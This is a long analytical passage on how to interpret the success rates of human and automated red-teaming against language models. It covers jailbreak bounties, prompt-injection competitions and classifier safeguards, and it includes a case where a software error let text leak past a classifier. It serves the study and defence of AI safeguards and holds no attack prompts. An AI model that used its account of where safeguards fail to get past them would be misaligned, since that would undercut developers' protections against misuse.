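Some public exercises don't count attempts. In September and October 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran one with NIST, the US standards institute, and any adult living in the United States could join. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three language models give harmful dietary advice, invent nonsensical travel plans, or reveal the endings of films and television programmes.

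The exercise shows that an organiser can recruit several hundred members of the public, but Kennedy and colleagues give no success rate. The organisers later chose the attackers for an in-person event from the 30 highest scorers, so any success rate from that event would describe only the best 7% of volunteers.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest from September 2025. Its 11 tasks required players to extract protected data from AI systems or manipulate the systems' output. Among active players, the completion rate fell from about 98% on the first task to 34% on the last, which took several steps.

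The 98% success rate is nearly circular because Bozdemir and colleagues define an active player as someone who solved at least one task. This excludes people who tried the first task but never solved any. Of the 504 people who registered, 213 (42%) solved the first task. Many of the others may never have tried it, so the success rate among people who did try must be between 42% and 98%.

The last task has a clearer record, but the rate still depends on who counts.

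| Group | Solved the last task |
|---|---|
| All 504 registered | 14.7% |
| 217 active players | 34.1% |
| 170 who started the task | 43.5% |
| 124 who solved at least ten of the 11 tasks | 58.9% |

Of the 93 active players who solved fewer than ten tasks, 46 tried the last task and only one solved it. In this contest at least, the attackers' skill mattered more than their number. A test with average players could have shown that almost nobody could break this system, while a test with the stronger group would have shown that most of them could.

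These rates are also much higher than the competitions' because they count a success after any number of tries. Players solved a task in about 84% of the 2,116 sessions they started, but a session could include many messages. The organisers deliberately made the last task harder, and 47 of the 217 active players never started it, so the fall from 98% to 34% doesn't measure hardening either.

### Smaller and newer tests

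Newer models have replaced many of those in these competitions, and more recent results from human attackers are scarce. Dziemian and colleagues hoped to publish quarterly updates, but Gray Swan's *Latest News* listed no further competition results by August 2026. At the end of that month, CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a competition open to anyone, with $100,000 in prizes.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection that shows outside text to the agent as an image. Seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours attacking agents, at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, and 386 of them (13.3%) succeeded against at least one model, with the text delivered either normally or as an image.

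The 13.3% figure is higher than the average rate against a single model, because one success on any model was enough. It also mixes attacks on the defence with attacks on ordinary text, so it isn't a success rate against a hardened system. The study reports the time spent, which Guo and colleagues don't. Its experts needed about 22 minutes and $52 per successful strategy.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, set a more demanding standard in a January 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*. Attackers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get a protected model to answer eight harmful questions. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. An attack that succeeded on only five would not count as high-risk,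 though most standards would treat it as a serious weakness.

The total number of attempts in that test included only queries from users whom the safeguards had refused more than 5% of the time. This filter was meant to exclude people who were using their free access for something else. It is a good idea, because their queries would inflate the number of attempts and make the model look safer. But it could also exclude an unusually skilled attacker whose queries rarely trigger a refusal, so an organiser who copies it should check the excluded users for successes by hand.

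Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, the rate within 15 attempts was 2.0%. It isn't clear whether people wrote these attacks, so the figures shouldn't be counted as human success rates, but they can be used to check the formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be 38%. The actual rate was about half that, probably because some targets failed quickly and others hardly ever did.

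Competition organisers also need to check for successes that have nothing to do with the model. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a contest between automated attackers and defenders that recorded 4,277 attacker wins in 18,422 battles. Excluding wins caused by the infrastructure removed about a fifth of these, leaving 3,439. Success rates for automated attackers aren't comparable with those for people, but a public competition for people could have the same problem.

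### Which rates are comparable

The table compares the main human results. For paid workers, the rate per attempt is the number of broken tasks divided by the total number of attempts.

| Exercise | Attackers and incentive | Target | Unit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | 127 workers; base pay and shared bounty | GPT-5-Mini | Task (attempt) | 36.2% (1.1%) |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Same workers and pay | Hardened GPT-5-Mini | Task (attempt) | 11.7% (0.22%) |
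| OpenAI, 2026 | Same workers and pay | Hardened GPT-5-Mini with monitor | Task (attempt) | 7.1% (0.16%) |
| Agent competition, 2025 | Almost 2,000 entrants; $171,800 in prizes | 22 models | Attempt | 3.46% (1.47% to 6.49% by model) |
| Prompt injection competition, 2026 | 464 entrants; $40,000 in prizes | 13 models | Attempt | 3.2% (0.5% to 8.5% by model) |
| Same competition | Same entrants and prizes | Same models | Submission | 12.8% |
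| Ten-day contest, 2025 | 217 active players; incentive not reported | First and last of 11 tasks | Active player | 98% and 34% |
| Expert test, 2026 | Seven specialists; about $20,000 in total | Several models, with and without a defence | Strategy that worked on any model | 13.3% |
| NIST exercise, 2024 | 457 enrolled; incentive not reported | Three models | None | Not reported |

The first three rows are the most comparable, because the same pool of workers faced the same types of rule for the same kind of pay. A developer could reasonably conclude that hardening cut these workers' success per task by about two thirds. Large differences between models within each competition are probably real too. With 110,089 chats on one model and 76,228 on the other, chance can't explain the gap between 1.47% and 6.49%, and the bias from free choice would have to be very large to reverse it. A gap as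 small as the one between 2.41% and 2.44%, which separated two neighbouring models in the 2025 ranking, doesn't show that either model is more robust.

Rows from different exercises are hard to compare. The original GPT-5-Mini failed on 1.1% of attempts, about a third of the rate for the average model in either competition. The competitions may have attracted more skilled attackers, or their scenarios may have offered more ways to succeed. Either explanation is more likely than a small model without special hardening being more robust than most of the leading models of its time.

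The two competitions look more alike, since both ran on the same platform, offered prizes and counted individual chats. Their overall rates of 3.46% and 3.2% are nearly equal, but this doesn't show that models had stopped improving, because the second competition used different models and scenarios, allowed only planted text, and required the agent to hide the attack. The 27.1% rate for planted text in 2025 is more than eight times the 3.2% in 2026, but most of that difference could come from the different denominator and the stricter definition of success.

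An organiser who pays crowdworkers to attack a new hardened model therefore has only one close precedent among these exercises. Its 11.7% success rate is a poor target, because it depends on the 19 types of rule and about 52 attempts per task. It would be more useful to copy the design, have the same workers also attack an earlier version of the model, and report the ratio of the two success rates along with the number of attempts on each.

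## What a low or zero count can show

A developer whose attackers succeed on 0.2% of attempts can't tell from that rate alone how many failures the model has left. The success rate, Σ A(x)F(x), depends on which inputs the attackers try, A(x), and which inputs the model fails on, F(x), and one measured total can't determine both.

### Two models with the same success rate

Suppose attackers use familiar kinds of input for 99.5% of their attempts and unfamiliar kinds for the other 0.5%. A "sparse" model fails at the same low rate on both kinds. A "patchy" model never fails on familiar inputs but fails on 40% of unfamiliar ones.

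| | Sparse model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on familiar inputs | 0.2% | 0% |
| Failure rate on unfamiliar inputs | 0.2% | 40% |
| Success rate per attempt | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of no success in 1,000 attempts | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Chance of exactly one | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Chance of exactly two | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Chance of three or more | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Success rate if half the attempts are unfamiliar | 0.2% | 20% |

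Any given count is as likely for one model as for the other, so no count is evidence for either. A hundred thousand more attempts by the same people would make the estimate of 0.2% more precise but wouldn't help tell the models apart. New attackers who divided their attempts evenly, however, would break the patchy model about once in five tries.

Recording which attempts succeeded, as well as how many, can help show where a model is weak. On the patchy model, every success would come from the roughly five unfamiliar attempts in each thousand. An organiser who sorted the attempts by kind might notice that two of those five had worked and ask the attackers to try more like them. If no attempt succeeded, the organiser couldn't do this, but could still seed failures in unfamiliar places to test whether these attackers find them.

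### The bound from zero successes

A count of zero does limit how high the success rate of these particular attackers could be. If each of n independent attempts has the same chance p of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With no successes in 1,000 attempts, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the attackers would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand.

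An organiser can use the same formula to check in advance whether an exercise is large enough. If the true success rate is 0.2% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one success, but 100 attempts have only an 18% chance. A 95% chance requires about 1,500 attempts.

If there are a few successes, a larger number replaces the 3. It is about 4.7 for one success, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 10.5 for five. One success in 1,000 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.47%, compared with 0.3% for none. The two results are fairly similar as evidence about the rate, even though "one person broke it" sounds very different from "nobody broke it".

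All these bounds apply only to attackers like those in the exercise, with similar skills, tools, instructions and time. On the patchy model, 1,000 attempts with familiar inputs would all fail, and the organiser would calculate a bound of 0.3%. That bound would be correct for people who stick to familiar inputs, but it wouldn't apply to anyone else.

### Attempts that resemble each other

The 3/n bound also assumes independent attempts. An attacker who revises a draft fifty times is often testing one idea, and if the idea is bad, all fifty attempts are likely to fail together. A common correction divides the number of attempts by

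1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ measures how closely the results within a group resemble each other. At ρ = 0, attempts in the same group are no more alike than any others. At ρ = 1, every attempt in a group has the same result, so a group of any size counts as one attempt.

Guo and colleagues' workers made about 52 attempts per task on the hardened model. Suppose a smaller exercise has 20 tasks with 52 attempts each, and all 1,040 fail. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 51 × 0.1 = 6.1, so the 1,040 attempts give about as much information as 170 independent ones. The upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.29% to 1.8%.

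| Assumed ρ | Divisor | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,040 | 0.29% |
| 0.01 | 1.51 | 689 | 0.44% |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 170 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 26.5 | 39 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 52 | 20 | 15% |

The bound depends heavily on ρ, but the organiser can't estimate ρ from an exercise with no successes, because identical results don't show how results cluster. The organiser could instead estimate it from attacks by the same people on a weaker model, where some succeed, and report the bound for several values of ρ. The correction is also approximate here, since statisticians derived it for the variance of an average, not for a count of zero.

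The problem is worse when groups vary widely in size, because m should then be the size of the group that a typical attempt belongs to, which can be far larger than the average group. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, entrants averaged about 585 attempts, but the 50 most active made about 4,800 each, so a typical attempt came from someone who had made more than 4,000. Even with a ρ of 0.01, the competition's roughly 272,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones.

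### A bounty programme that found no universal jailbreak

Anthropic ran one of the largest exercises to end with a count of zero. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, here meaning one that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two classifiers protected the model, one checking what users typed and the other checking the model's answers. An answer again counted only if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer, and about $95,000 in total.

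*Constitutional Classifiers* counts 183 of the 405 people invited as active, meaning that they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. The researchers used activity logs and participants' self-reported hours to estimate the working time at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They warn that the self-reports may have made this estimate too high.

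| Unit | Number without a universal jailbreak | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, main estimate | 4,720 | One per 1,570 hours |
| Hours, low estimate | 3,242 | One per 1,080 hours |
| Active participants | 183 | 1.6% of participants |
| Reports | 113 | 2.7% of reports |

The bound per participant is the easiest to defend. One person's hours aren't independent of each other, and the bound per hour assumes that someone is as likely to succeed in the first hour as in the fiftieth. Results from different people are probably more independent, unless those people share ideas. A bound of 1.6% still allows about five successes among 300 people of similar ability.

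The zero also depends on what the researchers chose to count. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had worked because a software error let participants see more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers excluded it because the classifier had worked as intended. This is reasonable for a test of the classifier, though a user could have exploited the same error in a real product. Counting it would raise the bound per participant from 1.6% to 2.6%.

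Participants did get partial results. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, although the researchers thought that many of the best reports had exploited weaknesses in the grading. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. This stricter result is less reassuring than it looks, because payment required only half that detail and participants had no financial reason to provide more. The researchers acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks.

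The prototype's count was zero partly because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A model that refused everything would do even better against attackers, so a low success rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. The researchers later built a version that increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but the bounty's participants did not attack it.

### The public demonstration

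From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. They had to pass eight levels, each with a question related to chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, another had found a borderline one, and the other two had used methods that didn't qualify.

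This result is compatible with the earlier zero. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is 0.3%, and even four successes would be 1.2%, below the 1.6% bound from the bounty programme. The comparison is loose because the demonstration used different questions and an automatic grader that gave participants quick feedback. The count of 339 may also be too low. Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first level, which is also the total given for all participants, so the total probably leaves out people who never passed that level.

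If the demonstration had stopped after five days, its count would also have been zero. If people worked evenly throughout the week, they had spent about 2,640 hours by then, so the upper bound would have been one complete success per 880 hours. At that rate, the remaining 1,060 hours would have produced about 1.2 successes on average, and four or more only about 3% of the time, so the success rate had probably risen. People needed time to work through the levels and learn what worked, and on the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. A bound from the first week of an exercise may not hold for the second, even if the same people continue.

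Anthropic also found that its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions and that regrading would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. It regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed level seven but not level eight, because a single grading error for each could have raised the number of successes from four to as many as six.

### Comparing very small counts

Anthropic continued the bounty programme with newer safeguards. The January 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers* reports how many high-risk vulnerabilities attackers found in four versions. An attack counted as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of eight questions. The intervals in the table are too narrow because they treat the queries as independent.

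| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of inputs and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One check of the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cheap check first, stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The researchers describe the final version as the most robust, and it had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability. If the final version were exactly as vulnerable as the original, the 14 vulnerabilities would still split at least this favourably to it about 15% of the time. The improvement may well be real, since the researchers had fixed known weaknesses, but these counts are only modest evidence for it.

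Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. This gives an upper bound of one jailbreak per 580 hours, much weaker than the bound of one per 1,570 hours from the original bounty programme. A developer who compared only the two zero counts could easily miss that the newer one came from far fewer hours.

The clearest example of a bound that applied only to the people tested comes from the version that runs a low-compute check first. Over 569,000 queries, no attack in the bounty programme got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Taken at face value, this implies a success rate below about one in 190,000 queries. Yet experts outside the programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the same system. This is consistent with the bound, because the experts had skills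 and tools that the bounty's participants may have lacked.

### What a discovery curve adds

A single count also leaves out when the successes occurred. A discovery curve shows this by plotting successes so far against attempts so far. If the curve flattens, later attempts are succeeding less often, perhaps because the attackers have run out of ideas or started to tire. If it stays straight, the attackers are still succeeding at the same rate and would probably have found more with more time.

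Dziemian and colleagues report that in the indirect prompt injection competition, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate against all 13 models, even the most robust, until the end. Each model's total therefore depended on when the organisers closed the competition.

However, the straight curves don't show that entrants kept finding new weaknesses. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so someone could change a few words of a successful attack and add another success. Among 2,679 successes the researchers examined more closely, one person had contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers also didn't repair the models during the competition, so a single weakness could keep a model's curve straight indefinitely.

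Several curves also became steeper between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that entrants had found effective strategies and started reusing them. An organiser who stopped at 4,000 attempts would have measured a lower success rate on those models and might have attributed it to the models' robustness.

A curve showing how many kinds of failure attackers have found would be more useful. It rises only when they find a new kind, so it flattens as they run out of kinds they can find. Sorting the successes into kinds takes judgement, but it shouldn't take long because there are few successes on a hardened model.

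### Estimating the kinds nobody has found

The kinds of failure that attackers have found only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once and n is the number of attempts. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed such estimates while breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War.

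The formula comes from imagining that each of the n attempts, in turn, came last. That attempt would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other attempt had produced the same kind, which is true of exactly f₁ attempts. If the next attempt is like the others, its chance of revealing a new kind of failure is therefore about f₁/n.

Suppose two exercises each have 20 successes in 1,000 attempts. In the first, the successes fall into five kinds, which occurred nine, six, two, two and one times. In the second, they fall into 14 kinds, of which one occurred four times, three twice and ten once.

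| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Kinds found | 5 | 14 |
| Kinds found once | 1 | 10 |
| Kinds found twice | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind | 0.1% | 1% |
| Estimated total number of kinds | about 5 | about 31 |

The last row uses a formula that ecologists apply to species. With S kinds found and f₂ of them found exactly twice, the estimated total is

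S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

For the exercise with many kinds, this gives 14 + 0.999 × 100/6, or about 31, so its attackers have apparently found fewer than half of the kinds they could eventually find. Although both models have the same success rate, repairing the known failures would help far more in the exercise with few kinds.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods into software testing. He was studying fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of random inputs in the hope of making other software crash. He treats each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught and each distinct behaviour of the software as a species. In one example, a fuzzer attacked a widely used image library for a week without causing a single crash. Böhme counted the paths that inputs took through the library's code:

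- After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million.
- After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 had, and the chance was about 0.8 in a million.

The method can therefore be useful even when testers have found no failures. Böhme treats a crash as a new species, so the chance of meeting any new species is at least as high as the chance of a first crash. The estimate can then serve as an upper bound on the remaining risk, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes. If an organiser counted only kinds of failure, finding none would make both f₁ and the estimate zero, even though failures might remain.

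An organiser could do something similar with attacks on a language model by sorting all attempts, including failed ones, into kinds. If 40 of 1,000 failed attempts were the only ones of their kind, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt would be of a new kind is about 4%. This is far more cautious than the 3/n bound of 0.3%, and the Good–Turing estimate is the higher of the two whenever more than three kinds have occurred exactly once. But the estimate depends on how the attempts are sorted. If the organiser used only ten broad kinds, with many attempts in each, f₁ would be zero and the model would appear to carry no remaining risk. A computer can identify paths through code by a fixed rule, but people have to decide whether two attacks are of the same kind, so they should agree on the categories before they see the results.

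Like the simpler bounds, the estimate covers only what the tester could have tried. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs his fuzzer could generate from its starting files. For a group of people, the estimate covers only attacks they might have thought of. On the patchy model, the estimated number of undiscovered kinds could be close to zero if the attackers would never think of the unfamiliar inputs.

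Estimates of the remaining risk can also be too low when attackers learn from earlier attempts. Many fuzzers use earlier results to choose later inputs, so their chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, warn that an engineer who uses the usual estimates to decide when to stop may be badly misled, because a campaign could take orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated risk. They propose estimators that account for this effect in fuzzers. People adapt less predictably, so a falling Good–Turing estimate is better used as a reason to bring in different attackers than as proof that the search is complete.

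### How low a rate testing can establish

Even with ideal attackers and perfect grading, testing can't establish very low failure rates in a practical number of attempts. Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in 1993, as did Littlewood and Strigini. By the 3/n bound, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent attempts without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion.

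In the exercise on Anthropic's final version, attackers made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. At that speed, three million attempts would take 26,000 hours, about 13 years of full-time work for one person. If attempts clustered as in the earlier example, with a divisor of 6.1, it would take about 80 years. Showing a rate below one in a billion would require a thousand times as much work.

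| Rate to rule out | Attempts without a failure | Years of work if independent | Years of work with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.3 | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 13 | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 13,000 | 80,000 |

Whether such low rates matter depends on how often people will attack the model and how much harm a single success could do.

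Hamlet and Taylor, as Böhme summarises them, argued that however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, nobody can say with any confidence that none exists. Böhme accepts that testing can't prove the absence of vulnerabilities, but argues that it can put an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal one. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) likewise defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input reveals a bug. These positions are compatible, because a developer can learn that people like the testers will seldom succeed and still not know whether the model has a failure that a different attacker could trigger every time.

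Automated attackers can make millions of attempts at little expense, but what they find still depends on where they look. If they find a failure after two million attempts and the developer retrains the model, those attempts tested only the old version. Most of them would probably fail against the new version too, but retraining can introduce new weaknesses, so the developer also can't simply add the next million attempts to the first two million.

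## Finding out whether the model is strong or the attackers are weak

The number of successful attacks alone can't show whether the model is strong or the attackers are weak, so a developer has to change something other than the number of attempts. The developer can bring in attackers who think differently or a program trained to attack the model, or can plant failures in the model and see whether the original attackers find them. If a new attacker succeeds, the original ones missed something, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the model is strong, because both may have missed the same thing.

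### Sending different people

Most of the injuries that Redwood's contractors got past the filter were indirect, such as a hint that a character's father had died. Ziegler and colleagues report that one of the researchers then used the same rewriting tool and, in about an hour, produced a story that passed the filter even though a character unambiguously dies. (Ziegler's retrospective mentions a blatant failure that took around 40 minutes, which may be a different example.) The filter therefore still had blatant failures, though the contractors' typical results gave little sign of them.

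The contractors were at least as fast as the researcher, needing only 26 minutes per success against the hardened filter with the same tool. The researcher found a different kind of failure, which the paper attributes partly to researchers' different rules of thumb. Their goals may also have differed, since the contractors only had to get some injury past the filter, while the researcher probably set out to find a shocking one. Redwood could have separated the two explanations by asking the contractors for blatant injuries only. We also don't know how often researchers tried this and failed, so the example proves that such failures existed but doesn't give a success rate.

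The indirect prompt injection competition shows how much can depend on who enters. Dziemian and colleagues sampled the successful attacks and found five families of near-identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. Nine entrants contributed to one family, but each of the other four came from a single person. If any of those four people hadn't entered, the organisers might have missed that family entirely, even with fifty more entrants like the rest.

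A second group also makes it possible to estimate what both groups have missed. Suppose group A finds 8 kinds of failure, group B finds 10, and 4 kinds appear on both lists. Group B found half of what A found, so perhaps it found half of everything. Its 10 kinds would then imply a total of 20:

estimated total = (kinds A found × kinds B found) / kinds both found = 8 × 10 / 4 = 20

The groups have found 14 kinds between them, so about six remain unfound. This estimate assumes that the kinds A finds are no easier for B to find than the others. In practice, both groups tend to find the easy kinds, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Two groups with identical habits could produce identical lists, and the estimate of what remained would then be zero. The second group should therefore differ from the first as much as possible in background, tools and instructions.

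### Running late attacks on earlier versions

Redwood kept all four versions of its filter and ran each set of successful attacks through every version. The final version stopped most of the attacks that had got past earlier versions. The attacks that got past the final version also worked on the earlier ones, so most of its failures had been there from the start.

Against the original filter, the contractors succeeded every 13 minutes with the tool, so they had no reason to look for harder failures. They found those only after adversarial training had removed the easier ones. A list of failures from an early round, however long, is likely to contain the easiest ones.

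The same test can set an upper limit on the share of failures an early group found. Suppose the first round produced 20 kinds of failure, and later rounds produced 30 more that also work on the original model. The first group then found at most 40% of the original model's kinds of failure (20 of 50), since others may still be unknown. Researchers can run the test without new attackers if they have kept the old versions of the model and a record of every successful attack. But it works only after later rounds have finished, and it can't reveal a failure that nobody has found.

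OpenAI's results with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, fit the same pattern. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several versions of GPT-5, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier ones. But some failures are specific to one model. In a smaller experiment, they trained an attacker against nine models and tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight, and many didn't transfer. If an attack works on a new version of a model but fails on an old one, retraining may have introduced the failure.

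### Sending a program

Redwood also tried to build an automated attacker, without much success. A program can learn to attack only if it gets feedback on whether its attacks succeed, and on this task only people could reliably recognise an injury. Another language model couldn't replace them, because if it recognised injuries better than the filter did, the researchers could have turned it into a better filter.

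Ziegler and colleagues tried to get around this by training two filters on somewhat different data and rewarding the program for stories on which the two strongly disagreed. One of the filters had to be wrong, but often the mistake was a false alarm about a harmless story. The program also kept writing similar stories. They didn't pursue the idea far enough to measure how well it worked.

Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by using rules that a short program can check. A version of GPT-5 without its safety training attacked their hardened GPT-5-Mini, and the attacker's success rate kept rising on all three types of task. The hardened model didn't change, so the low success rate at the start was at least partly due to a weak attacker.

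This evidence has limits. The attacker practised on the same tasks that the researchers used to measure its success, and a model that never changes is easier to attack than a product that its developer keeps repairing. After long training, a program may also find a failure that a person would never have found.

An automated attacker can be weak for much the same reasons as a person. Wallace and colleagues gave an automated attacker a fixed number of queries to a model. The attacker solved more problems when it could see each result before writing its next attack than when it made the same number of independent tries, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. A report that an automated attacker found nothing therefore means little unless we know how many queries it made and whether it learned from them.

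Attackers can also be weak because their attacks lack variety. In early experiments, attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different models gave better results because an attacker had to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Guo and colleagues trained their attacker against a single fixed model, so its attacks may have become narrow, and a more varied attacker might have done better.

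Two other experiments show that a program's low success rate can be misleading. In one, attacker and defender trained together. The attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Anyone who tested the defender during a drop would have recorded a low rate that didn't last.

In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks, in three runs. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept succeeding. A tester with only GPT-5.5 would have seen the discovery curve flatten and could have concluded that the agent had few failures left. Both attackers faced the same target, so the flattening clearly came from the attacker, though the size of the difference is uncertain with only ten tasks and three runs.

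### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from OpenAI's internal rebuild of the indirect prompt injection competition, and GPT-Red had not trained on them. Taken at face value, this means people had missed most of GPT-5.1's failures.

It isn't clear what the 13% is a share of. In the announcement it is a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues refer to average attack success rates in their paper. It probably isn't the share of scenarios that anyone broke, because the competition's data imply a higher figure. The organisers' collection of successful attacks has at most nine for each model in each scenario, and it includes 109 on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could have supplied no more than 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13. That is at least 35%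 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and GPT-5.1 was tested only on those in the second wave.

The 13% is more likely an average over individual attacks, including many by casual entrants. The competition's success rate per submission was 12.8%, but that figure covers all 13 models. OpenAI may also have used only some of the scenarios, which would change the calculation. If 35% is closer to what people achieved together, GPT-Red still did about twice as well, rather than six times as well.

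The two sides also worked under different conditions.

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with the target | Met GPT-5.1 under an invented name, late in the competition | Trained against earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, which may have included GPT-5.1 |
| Feedback | Saw the agent's response to each attempt, and a verdict if they submitted it | Could query the target, with feedback that can include the agent's full record, word probabilities and graders' verdicts |
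| Number of tries | Several before each submission, but fewer on GPT-5.1 than on any other model | Several before each final attack |
| Division of effort | Chose among 13 models | Concentrated on one |

Wallace and colleagues don't describe any attempt to equalise the number of tries. Their results for GPT-5.5 suggest that the number matters. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without querying the target. It did much better with queries, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of the gap between 13% and 84% therefore comes from access to the target and part from GPT-Red's training. A fairer test would give skilled people and GPT-Red the same number of queries on GPT-5.1 and compare their best attacks in every scenario.

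OpenAI also trained the attacker, built the target and ran the test, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. The comparison couldn't have measured this ability, because the scenarios were fixed in advance.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The apparent robustness of this model depends heavily on who or what attacks it.

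| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from the competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red, attacking directly through messages | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, planting text in the rebuilt competition | just under 4% |
| Strong or unfamiliar attacks that OpenAI kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |

A developer who had only replayed the human attacks would have found no failures. But the first and third rows don't show that programs are better attackers than people, because nobody revised the human attacks for GPT-5.6. People with live access to the model might well have succeeded. The last row includes attacks that OpenAI selected for their strength, so its rates don't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

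The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that stronger attacks succeed about 3.8% of the time, so many would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of at least one success. Comparing this rate with the 84% for GPT-5.1 doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is about twenty times as robust, because OpenAI describes one as a share of scenarios and the other as an average over attempts.

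### Other comparisons of people and programs

Nine months earlier, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite view in *The Attacker Moves Second*, calling people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence. In their competition, more than 500 people together broke every scenario and a fixed set of attacks broke none, but a fixed set is much weaker than a trained program.

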